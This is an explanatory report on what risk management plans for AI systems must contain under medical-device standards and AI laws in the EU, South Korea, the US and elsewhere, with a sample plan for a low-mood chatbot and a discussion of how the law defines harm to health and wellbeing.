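# Risk management plans for AI systems before deployment: contents, residual risk and harm to health and wellbeing

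## What is a risk management plan, and who must write one?

A risk management plan is a document in which a product's maker sets out how it will identify the ways the product could hurt people, assess and reduce those risks, and monitor the product once people are using it. The maker also states who is responsible for each task, and writes the plan before starting the risk analysis. Engineers wrote such plans for machines and medical devices long before anyone did so for artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers in the EU, South Korea and several US states have since extended the idea to certain AI systems, under a confusing variety of names and with start dates as late as 2028.

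### From hazard to residual risk

An electric kettle illustrates the vocabulary of risk management. Boiling water is a hazard, which means a possible source of harm. Leaving a full kettle at the edge of the worktop, with the cord hanging where a toddler can grab it, creates a hazardous situation because the child can now reach the hazard. If the child pulls the cord and is scalded, the scald is the harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so a rare scald that puts a child in hospital can matter more than frequent minor splashes on the fingers.

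The kettle's manufacturer can shorten the cord, fit a locking lid and print a warning on the base. These are mitigations, measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm (safety standards call them risk controls). A few children will still get burned, and the risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk. The manufacturer also has to consider the overall residual risk, which is all the kettle's residual risks taken together, including electric shock and fire.

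Separating the hazardous situation from the harm is useful because each step has its own probability, and multiplying them gives the probability of harm. In an invented example, if 1 kettle in 100 ends up within a toddler's reach during a year, and 1 in 1,000 of those situations ends in a scald, the chance of a scald is 1 in 100,000 per kettle per year. A shorter cord reduces the chance that the kettle ends up within reach, while the locking lid reduces the chance that this leads to a scald and makes any scalds that do happen less severe.

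Consider software that reads chest X-rays and marks the ones that look normal, so that radiologists can spend less time on them. The hazard is a "normal" mark on a scan that shows an early tumour. The hazardous situation arises when a radiologist relies on the mark and sends the patient home. The harm is a cancer that grows for another year without treatment. Because this harm depends on a professional's decision, the same wrong mark does much less damage in a hospital where a second doctor reads every scan than in one without that check. The provider (the company that develops the software and puts it on the market) therefore cannot state the risk without stating who will use the software and how.

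Safety law relies on a system's intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider offers it. *Recital 65* in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, includes advertising and sales statements in the intended purpose as well as the instructions (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a careful manual does not make up for reckless advertising. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For example, a provider should foresee that a hospital (the deployer, which uses the system in its own work) might run software meant for adults on children's scans because the machine has no other software.

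### Four documents that are easy to confuse

The plan comes first, and it contains the risk acceptability criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether a residual risk may stand. These are fixed early because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the test results can set it just above whatever the tests showed. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk management rule in the EU AI Act, takes the same precaution by requiring providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It also requires a "risk management system" that the provider must plan, run, document and keep up to date. Article 9 doesn't call any document a "plan", but in practice these requirements are hard to meet without writing one.

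The risk management file holds the records a company produces as it carries out the plan. For the X-ray software, these would include the list of hazards, the estimated probabilities, the test reports, and the record of who accepted which residual risk and why. In medical-device practice, the file also includes the plan. A regulator needs the other documents to find out what the company did, because the plan only covers what it intended to do.

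An impact assessment describes how a system will affect the people concerned, and the deployer often writes it. The hospital might assess whether patients from one ethnic group will get more false reassurance than others, or whether patients can find out that software screened their scan and ask for a human reading. This partly overlaps with risk management, since a missed tumour belongs in both documents. But an impact assessment can also cover a loss of privacy or an unfair refusal where nobody is injured, and it need not estimate probabilities.

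A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice developed in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The writer starts with a claim, such as "this software is safe enough for screening adults in hospitals with a second reader", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A risk management file can be complete without anyone having made that argument, and a safety case can persuade readers even when the file supporting it has little in it.

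### From medical devices to AI law

The definitions of hazard, harm and risk come from general product-safety standards. The most developed version for health products is ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which sets out five steps in order: planning, analyzing risks, mitigating them, evaluating the residual risk, and monitoring after sale.

The EU AI Act adopts much of this. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", wording that is familiar from medical-device engineering. It also lets a company that already runs a risk procedure under another EU law combine the two. The main addition is that Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A method developed for problems such as scalds and faulty pumps has no obvious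 scale for the severity of an unfair decision.

### Who must write one, and from when

The table gives the position in December 2026. A "frontier" model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

| Who | What they must write | Applies from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI systems, EU | A documented risk management system for each system | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (inside regulated products) | Binding law, duties not yet applicable |
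| Makers of AI medical devices, EU and US | EU: a plan for each device. US: a documented risk management process | EU: 26 May 2021. US: 2 February 2026, under the current quality rules | Binding and in force |
| Operators of high-impact AI, South Korea | A risk management programme and a user protection plan | 22 January 2026 | Binding, with fines suspended until January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | An impact assessment and test results for high-impact uses | 3 April 2026 | Binding on agencies as government policy, with waivers |
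| Large frontier developers, California | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 | Binding and in force |
| Large frontier developers, New York | A published framework of the same kind | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Large frontier developers, Illinois | A published framework of the same kind | 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, EU | A documented assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 2 August 2025 | Binding; the code of practice that details it is voluntary |

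The EU dates in the first row are new. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, had been working towards a deadline of 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment usually called the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports, and gave those providers another 16 months. Providers of AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, got an extra year.

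Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay leaves time for the EU's standardisation committee to publish the standards that will set out how providers can comply. It adds that market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale, still received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The authorities can already use these powers for other parts of the Act. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian communications regulator, describes one such part, a ban from 2 December 2026 on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. But a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU today has no duty under the AI Act to manage its risks in the way Article 9 describes.

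The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a risk management plan for every medical device, whether or not the AI Act applies. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so the provider of the X-ray software already needs a plan. If the software also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the plan will have to cover risks to fundamental rights from August 2028. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's current quality rules incorporate ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires a documented risk management process.

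South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree have applied in full since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act attaches duties to "high-impact" AI. In the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, this category includes the assessment of school pupils and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service, and the government can add further areas by decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that a ministry notice turns the Act's general duties into a documented risk programme that runs from design to retirement, with written policies and named people in charge. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is weaker, because operators must only "make efforts" to do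 so, as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) notes.

It is less clear how firmly the Korean rules bind in practice. At an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act for not making clear who has which management duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). The government is not yet imposing fines, and the grace period ends in January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, wants it extended because the detailed criteria are still unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, Electronic Times).

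For US federal agencies, the duty comes from a White House policy. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies one year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including tests before use and a written impact assessment. Agencies must follow the memorandum, but it is much weaker than a statute because an agency's own chief AI officer can waive individual requirements and members of the public cannot sue to enforce it.

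The three American state laws cover far fewer organisations. They apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write a framework. California's governor signed the first of these laws on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final text of that state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, a year before the duty to publish a framework begins.

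Secondary accounts can differ from the text of these laws. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets no minimum computing cost, so a model above the computing threshold would fall under the law even if its computing costs were $100 million or less. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that New York covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs.

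Unlike a medical-device plan, a frontier framework covers all of a developer's frontier models together and concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If a model worsened depression in thousands of separate users, that harm would fall outside the framework. The major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but New York's legislators wrote in their findings that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. The company still chooses much of the content, but once it has published the framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow it and up to $3 million for later ones.

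Much of the related guidance is voluntary. No general law requires companies to follow ISO 14971, although doing so is the usual way to satisfy medical-device regulators. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is optional for private companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers who breach them since August 2026. Britain has no binding law for developers of the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave its government new powers to regulate AI safety, which it had not used by October, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons (Rough, 2026).

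The American rows of the table are the most likely to change. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them against it. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois.

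Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot to support adults with low mood, and that it will have 100,000 users a year. If the company sells the chatbot in the EU as a treatment for depression, medical-device law already requires a risk management plan, but if it offers only friendly conversation, it may have no legal duty to write one.

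## What must the plan contain?

Clause 4.4 of ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has the most precise list of what a plan must contain. *Risk management plan*, a guide by the consultancy Johner Institute, divides the list into seven elements: the scope of the work, the people responsible, the requirements for reviewing the work, the risk acceptability criteria, the method for judging overall residual risk, the checks on mitigations, and the collection of information during and after production. Rules written for AI put more weight on the risks themselves, the people who bear them, and what happens when the system fails.

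In its guidance on the standard, ISO (2020) describes the seven elements as a minimum and advises companies to match the plan's level of detail to the risk. The plan can be a separate document or part of the company's quality records. It can also refer to other documents, such as a plan for clinical studies.

The example of the software that marks chest X-rays as normal shows the difference between a useful entry and a useless one. All figures in the examples about this software are invented.

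### The system and the people in charge

The scope identifies the product and the stages of its life that each part of the plan covers. ISO suggests describing the intended purpose in terms of the medical condition, patients, part of the body, users, setting and how the device works. AI software also needs a version number, because an update can change its behaviour while the name stays the same. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the AI Act's list of required technical documentation, includes the version and its relation to earlier ones.

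A good scope entry for the X-ray software would name version 2.3, adult patients, and hospitals where a second doctor reads every scan. It would exclude children. "AI-powered support for radiology" is too vague, because a reader couldn't tell whether the plan covers a child's scan.

The entry on responsibilities has to distinguish the people who do the work from those with authority to approve it. "The safety team is responsible for safety" identifies neither group. A better entry gives the head of clinical safety the decision on each residual risk and the power to stop the release, and names a deputy. The power to stop the release matters most, because approval provides little protection if the person giving it can't refuse.

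Government rules go further on assigning responsibility than on most other points. South Korean companies must name a responsible manager and publish that person's contact details, according to Baker Botts. The White House budget office (OMB) requires US agencies to use an internal reviewer who took no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign.

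### The risks and who bears them

Under ISO 14971, the risk analysis produces the full list of hazards, so the list goes in the risk management file. The plan only has to explain how the company will look for hazards. A provider covered by the EU AI Act would still benefit from putting a first list in the plan, because Article 9 requires it to identify both known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore covers a display that encourages tired radiologists to trust a "normal" mark, but not a hospital's shortage of radiologists.

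Plans often list "inaccurate outputs" as a risk, but this is a poor entry because it gives an engineer nothing specific to test. A good entry describes each step that leads to the harm, from the system wrongly marking a case "normal" to the patient being treated late.

The plan must also analyse foreseeable misuse, even when the instructions forbid it. ISO gives the example of a single-use device whose maker has printed a warning against reuse. Usability tests show that users understand the warning but that some will probably ignore it. The maker must then analyse reuse as a risk and may need a mitigation other than the warning. By the same reasoning, the plan must cover foreseeable use on children even if the manual prohibits it.

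Some plans list risks to the company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, instead of risks to people. AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, could encourage this confusion because it lists transferring a risk, for example by buying insurance, as a way to deal with it. Insurance may compensate someone after an injury, but it does not make the injury less likely. The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), expressly excludes the management of risks to organisations themselves.

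The entry on expected impacts should break them down by group. Suppose the X-ray software misses 39 of 1,000 tumours in a test, or 3.9%. It might have missed 27 of 900 tumours in patients over 50 (3%) but 12 of 100 in younger patients (12%). A plan that states only "high overall accuracy" would not show this difference. Annex IV requires the provider to document accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the system to be used, and Article 9 requires it to consider effects on under-18s and other vulnerable groups.

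The plan also needs a baseline for comparing impacts. OMB requires agencies to compare the expected benefit of an AI system with their existing process, and to consider the effects of both using and not using AI. For example, missing 39 tumours in 1,000 would be a reason to stop if radiologists working alone miss 20, but a reason to continue if they miss 80.

### Why the criteria come before the results

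A usable criterion for acceptable risk states a measure, a limit and the group it applies to. For example, a company could write, "We will not release the software if it misses more than 5 in 100 tumours in any age group." "We will reduce all risks to an acceptable level" only repeats the legal requirement. The plan also needs a rule for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, which are common with new AI systems. ISO explains that the company can base the criterion for these harms on severity alone.

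OpenRegulatory's *Risk Management Plan*, a template for medical software, shows the usual format. It has four levels of severity, from minor reversible damage to death, and five bands of probability, most of them 100 times less likely than the one before. A grid marks each combination as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, major irreversible damage is acceptable by default only if its probability is below 1 in a million uses. These values have no legal force and are meant for companies to adapt.

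A grid like this can mislead if the company leaves out the number of uses. At a rate of 1 in a million uses, software used a million times would cause at most about one such injury, but software used 100 million times could cause 100. The template therefore has a column for the expected number of events. It also has prompts such as "Enter number of estimated users here" and "Do the math!" A company that leaves these prompts in place has not set any criteria of its own.

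Under the standards, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for this but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft has the same provision for AI.

ISO advises companies to set the criteria before the risk assessment starts, and the X-ray test shows why. If the plan already limits missed tumours to 5 in 100 for every age group, the X-ray software fails, because it missed 12 in 100 among younger patients. If the company had set no limit, it could pick the overall figure of 3.9% and call that a pass. It could do so without bad faith, because by the time the results arrive it has spent its budget and promised customers a date, and 3.9% looks reasonable.

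Choosing the measure after testing also lets unsafe products pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing any single test. If the company runs ten independent tests and then decides which one counts, the chance that the product passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A company knows least about its product at the start, so it may choose poor limits. ISO 14971 lets the company change the plan, but it must record the change in the risk management file. CEN-CENELEC's draft also has a clause on "establishing and updating" the criteria. With a dated record, an auditor can see if the company raised a limit from 5 to 13 in 100 a week after the test. But setting criteria early doesn't stop the company from choosing a lax limit, such as 13 in 100, in the first place.

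### Mitigations and the overall risk

The plan has to explain how the company will verify that each mitigation is in the product and that it works. Suppose the X-ray software shows a warning when a scan is blurred. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the warning appears. Finding out whether radiologists look again when they see it requires a study with them, and ISO notes that checks on effectiveness can require usability studies or clinical data. If the plan has a weak entry, such as "the development team will test all safety features", the company usually does only the first check. Annex IV requires the people responsible to date and sign the test reports.

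The plan needs a separate entry for overall residual risk because small risks add up. If a product has 40 separate risks, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming a given patient, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,500. The total can therefore be unacceptable even when each risk is acceptable. Since the 2019 edition, ISO 14971 has required the plan to define a method for judging the total and criteria for accepting it. According to AAMI's foreword, these criteria can differ from those for individual risks, and the method can include reviewing data on similar products.

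A good entry states who will make this judgement, what evidence they will use and what comparison they will make. OpenRegulatory's template is unclear about the comparison. One passage describes weighing the total risk against the product's benefits, and another describes applying the grid for individual risks to their combined effects. A company that copies both should decide which result prevails if they differ.

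### After release

ISO expects companies to seek information actively as well as receive complaints, and to do more of this for new technologies whose risks they understand less well. For the X-ray software, an entry that said only "We will monitor user feedback" would be nearly useless, because a patient with a missed tumour doesn't know there is a reason to complain. A good entry might commit the company to checking every month, at five hospitals, whether patients with "normal" scans later received a cancer diagnosis. It would also state the miss rate at which an analyst must alert the head of clinical safety.

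Companies often replace this entry with a reference to a general procedure, as OpenRegulatory's template does. ISO accepts such references in some cases but says any device-specific monitoring requirements should be in the plan itself.

The response entry sets out what happens after an alert. For example, the head of clinical safety will switch off the "normal" marks in all hospitals the same day, and radiologists will go back to giving every scan a full reading. Writing only "We will take appropriate action" would leave every decision to be made during the emergency. The plan should also record who reports to the authorities and the legal deadline for doing so. OMB requires agencies to safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply with the minimum practices and, when appropriate, to give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

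The plan needs dates for reviews and a list of events that trigger one. "Annually or as needed" is weak because nobody has the job of deciding when a review is needed. *Risk management plans and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that before selling a device, the manufacturer must review whether it has carried out the plan. For AI, a change to the underlying model, including one made by an outside supplier, is an obvious trigger for another review. OMB requires reassessment after any "significant modification", which it defines as one that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading.

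### How the rules compare

The table compares the required contents of the plan. For the draft European standard, it shows where each subject appears in the standard's contents list, but that list alone doesn't establish whether clause 4.5 requires the plan itself to cover the subject.

| Subject | ISO 14971, clause 4.4 | EU AI Act, Article 9(1)–(2) and Annex IV | Draft prEN 18228 | South Korea's Act and decree | US memorandum M-25-21 |
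|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | Device and life-cycle stages | Intended purpose, provider and version | Clause 6.2.1 | High-impact systems, across the life cycle | Intended purpose and expected benefit |
| Responsibilities | People who do the work and people who approve it | Signatures on test reports | Clause 4.2 | Named manager with contact details | Independent reviewer and a signatory |
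| Foreseeable risks | Left to the later risk analysis | Known and foreseeable risks, including misuse | Clause 6.2 | Risk management plan | Potential impacts |
| Who bears them | No separate item | Accuracy by group; sources of discrimination | Annex C, on fundamental rights | User protection plan; "efforts" to assess effects on rights | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Acceptability criteria | Required | No separate item | Clause 4.4 | No separate item in the Act's list | No separate item |
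| Mitigations and checks | Checks on presence and effectiveness | Targeted measures; test logs and reports | Clause 9.2 | Human supervision; explanation measures | Mitigation plans and tests before use |
| Overall residual risk | Method and criteria | No separate item; Article 9(5) covers it | Clauses 4.4.3 and 10 | No separate item in the Act's list | No separate item |
| Monitoring | Information during and after production | Monitoring plan and analysis of its data | Clause 12 | Part of the life-cycle programme | Ongoing tests and human review |
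| Response | Left to a later clause | No separate item | Clause 12.4 | Escalation pathways | Fail-safe where practicable; appeals |
| Review and records | Requirements for review | Regular review; description of changes | Clauses 4.6 and 11 | Records kept for five years | Scheduled reassessment |

The largest gap is in the row on acceptability criteria. An American agency can complete every item in the memorandum without setting a limit on acceptable risk, because the official who signs may decide what is acceptable after reading the results. The memorandum also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

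South Korea's list also gives few criteria, but its rules let outsiders see part of the plan. Article 34 of the Act lists a risk management plan alongside measures to explain the system, a user protection plan and human supervision, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The draft decree required companies to post the plan's key contents online, including risk policies and the organisation behind them, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Companies may redact trade secrets, as Baker Botts notes. A company that uses another firm's system may rely on the measures the developer has taken if it doesn't substantially change what the system does. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that a government agency published guidelines for operators of high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect.

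In the EU, Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of the risk management system but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. prEN 18228 should eventually specify this. Small companies can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, under the European Commission's *Article 11*.

The draft's contents list suggests that it will emphasize acceptability criteria. The clause on these criteria comes before the clause on the plan and runs to about four pages, while the plan gets about one. Two annexes also deal with criteria. One includes a section on interference with fundamental rights, and the other covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The free sample contains the contents list and some of the definitions. The full text costs from €173.40, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN.

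In December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft, so following it doesn't yet create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. That presumption will apply only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The draft entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May. Finland's comment period closed on 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and Germany's closed on 11 November. *AI Risk Management*, a page by the standards seller iTeh Standards, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That would leave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems about eight months before their duties begin.

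The text may change little before then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the European standards bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. They would then deal with comments in the next version, so a flaw found this summer could remain in the first edition. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its formal vote as closed on 11 June.

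### A sample plan

This sample is for the invented chatbot that supports adults with low mood. A real plan would need a figure in place of each X before testing started.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and intended purpose | This plan covers version 1.0, from design to withdrawal. The chatbot offers text conversation and self-help exercises to adults with low mood, at home, with no clinician present. It is not for emergencies, diagnosis or advice on medicines. We expect 100,000 users a year. |
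| Responsibilities | The clinical safety lead, a psychiatrist, accepts or rejects each residual risk and can stop the release. The product manager carries out this plan but cannot accept risks. A psychologist from outside the development team reviews the file. |
| Known and foreseeable risks | The chatbot misses signs that a user may attempt suicide, and the user gets no help. It encourages a user to stop taking a medicine, and the user relapses. A user relies on it for months and puts off seeing a doctor. Teenagers sign up despite the age limit. |
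| Impacts and who bears them | Users in crisis face the gravest harm. The chatbot may miss more signs in messages from teenagers and from people writing in a second language, so we will report test results for each group. We will compare outcomes with those of similar people who do not use the chatbot. |
| Acceptability criteria | We will not release the chatbot if it misses more than X in 1,000 messages that show suicidal intent, in any group. If we cannot estimate the probability of a harm that could kill, we will not release the chatbot until we have tested a mitigation for it. Only the board can change these limits, and it must record the date and its reasons. |
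| Mitigations and checks | When the chatbot detects a crisis, it shows local emergency contacts and offers a call with a trained person. Engineers check that this happens in every version. Clinicians run a study to find out whether people use the contacts. |
| Overall residual risk | The clinical safety lead, the outside psychologist and a user representative estimate the total serious harm expected in a year. They compare it with the expected benefit and with similar products. They can reject the total even if every single risk has passed. |
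| Monitoring | Each week, clinicians read X conversations from users who have agreed to this. Each month, we contact X users, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. |
| Response | If the rate of missed signs passes X, or we learn of a death or suicide attempt, the on-call clinician decides within X hours whether to switch the chatbot off. Users then see a page of human contacts. The clinical safety lead notifies the authorities. |
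| Review | We review this plan before release, every quarter after that, and before any change to the underlying model, including changes by our supplier. We record each review and any change to the plan in the risk management file. |

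## What counts as harm to health or wellbeing?

No regulator in the EU, the United States or Canada has set a single numerical threshold for harm to health and wellbeing. The laws on frontier models do set a number, but only for deaths and serious injuries in a single catastrophe. For other products, a company has to distinguish three tests. The coverage test determines whether a rule applies to the product and to the kind of harm. The severity test determines whether a harm is bad enough to trigger a ban, a report or stricter checks. The acceptability test determines whether the company may release the product with the risk that remains.

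A user of the low-mood chatbot might talk to it until two in the morning every night for a month and sleep badly. EU product-safety law covers poor sleep, so this harm meets the coverage test. A month of bad sleep probably isn't severe enough for most legal purposes, whereas a suicide attempt clearly is. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on further facts, such as how many users lose sleep and what they gain from the chatbot. Even a serious harm can be so rare that the company may still release the product.

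### How far the law reaches beyond physical injury

The broadest definition of health comes from the World Health Organization, which counts people as healthy only if they are fully well in body, mind and social life, not just free of illness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, repeats this definition in recital 19. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret its articles, but they don't create duties by themselves. Recital 23 adds that a safety assessment should consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially that of children and other vulnerable people.

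Taken literally, the WHO definition can't serve as a legal limit, because hardly anyone enjoys complete social well-being and even a minor social disappointment would count as damage to health. In its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the European Commission reads the definition more narrowly. It says a product's design and foreseeable use should not put people's cognitive abilities at risk or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. It also names chatbots as an example of software that counts as a product. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Regulation means.

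A company that markets its chatbot as friendly conversation may escape the medical-device rules, but if it sells to EU consumers, the General Product Safety Regulation still requires an internal risk analysis and technical documentation. This is far less than a plan under ISO 14971, since the manufacturer can match the amount of documentation to the risks it has identified. The Regulation may not cover a subscription chatbot run on the company's own servers, because it excludes services and such a chatbot looks partly like one. However, the European Commission considers products that consumers use directly during a service to be covered, which would probably include the chatbot.

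Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including serious negative consequences for a person's "physical and mental well-being". A chatbot with 100,000 users is far too small for this duty to apply. The Act doesn't define wellbeing. Its wording seems to cover distress that no doctor would diagnose as an illness, but the word "serious" excludes passing irritation.

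*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that, under the Act's recitals, health includes psychological and public health as well as physical health. A provider with duties under Article 9 therefore can't leave depression or anxiety out of its risk analysis just because nobody was physically hurt.

### When a harm is serious

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act depend on "significant harm". One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, for example because of age or disability, and distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

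The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans set no numerical threshold for significant harm. Psychological, physical, financial and economic harm can all qualify. Authorities have to judge each case by the harm's severity, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and by the vulnerability of the people affected. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products.

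Authorities must also consider cumulative effects, which matter a great deal for chatbots. A chatbot that urges a lonely user to stay online every night for a year could leave the user with nobody else to talk to, even though each message does almost nothing by itself. A company that rates the severity of each message separately would miss this harm.

Canada grades severity more explicitly than the EU. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when federal institutions use software to make or help make administrative decisions about people. The institution answers a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which places the project on one of four levels. It covers the "health or well-being of individuals or communities", along with rights, economic interests and ecosystems. The last two columns of the table follow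 the directive as it stood in April 2024.

| Level | Effect on health or wellbeing | Usual duration | Share of maximum score | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person | Head of the department |
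| IV | Very high | Permanent | 76–100% | A person | Treasury Board |

These grades are easier to apply than the word "serious" alone because they consider how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. In a hypothetical case, software that delays a disability payment by a week might belong at level II. If it wrongly refuses payments, leaving people without income for a year, and their health collapses, level III or IV fits better.

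The scoring is much less convincing, because it measures the whole project rather than the harm. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about impact, which cover money and the environment as well as health, account for only 52 points, while questions about data account for 55. A project that scored the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is level II. A grave threat to health therefore can't lift a project to level III by itself, although real projects also collect points elsewhere.

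Two more scoring rules can lower the level. An institution that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, so a project at 55% falls to 47% and moves from level III to level II. The Government of Canada also tells institutions to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. An institution that has never looked into the effects on wellbeing can therefore get a lower score than one that has found a problem.

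The levels determine which safeguards an institution needs, but not whether a risk is acceptable. They don't apply to a commercial chatbot for people with low mood, because it makes no administrative decisions.

### The American line between wellness and medicine

In the United States, a chatbot maker's obligations can depend largely on whether its product counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes software from that definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), published on 6 January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to safety. The FDA does not intend to examine such products or enforce its device rules against them, including those on premarket review, quality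 systems and incident reports. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA warns that a product's inclusion doesn't establish that it is safe or effective.

The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim. A maker can promise help with a general state such as stress, sleep or self-esteem, without naming an illness. It can also name a chronic condition, but only to claim that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only where medical opinion generally accepts the link. For example, a maker can claim that software for tracking sleep, work and exercise may help people live well with anxiety, but not that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

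The table applies this to three invented versions of the low-mood chatbot. The placements are inferences because the FDA guidance mentions neither chatbots nor depression, although one of the agency's advisory committees had discussed generative AI for mental health two months earlier.

| Version | Advertising | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday companion | "Unwind and manage stress after a long day" | Wellness product, if low-risk | The claim concerns stress and names no illness |
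| Habit coach | "Encourages sleep and exercise routines, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with depression" | Arguably a wellness product, if low-risk | The claim follows the FDA's formula, but the FDA's own example concerns anxiety |
| Digital therapist | "Treats mild and moderate depression" | Medical device | The claim is to treat a disease |

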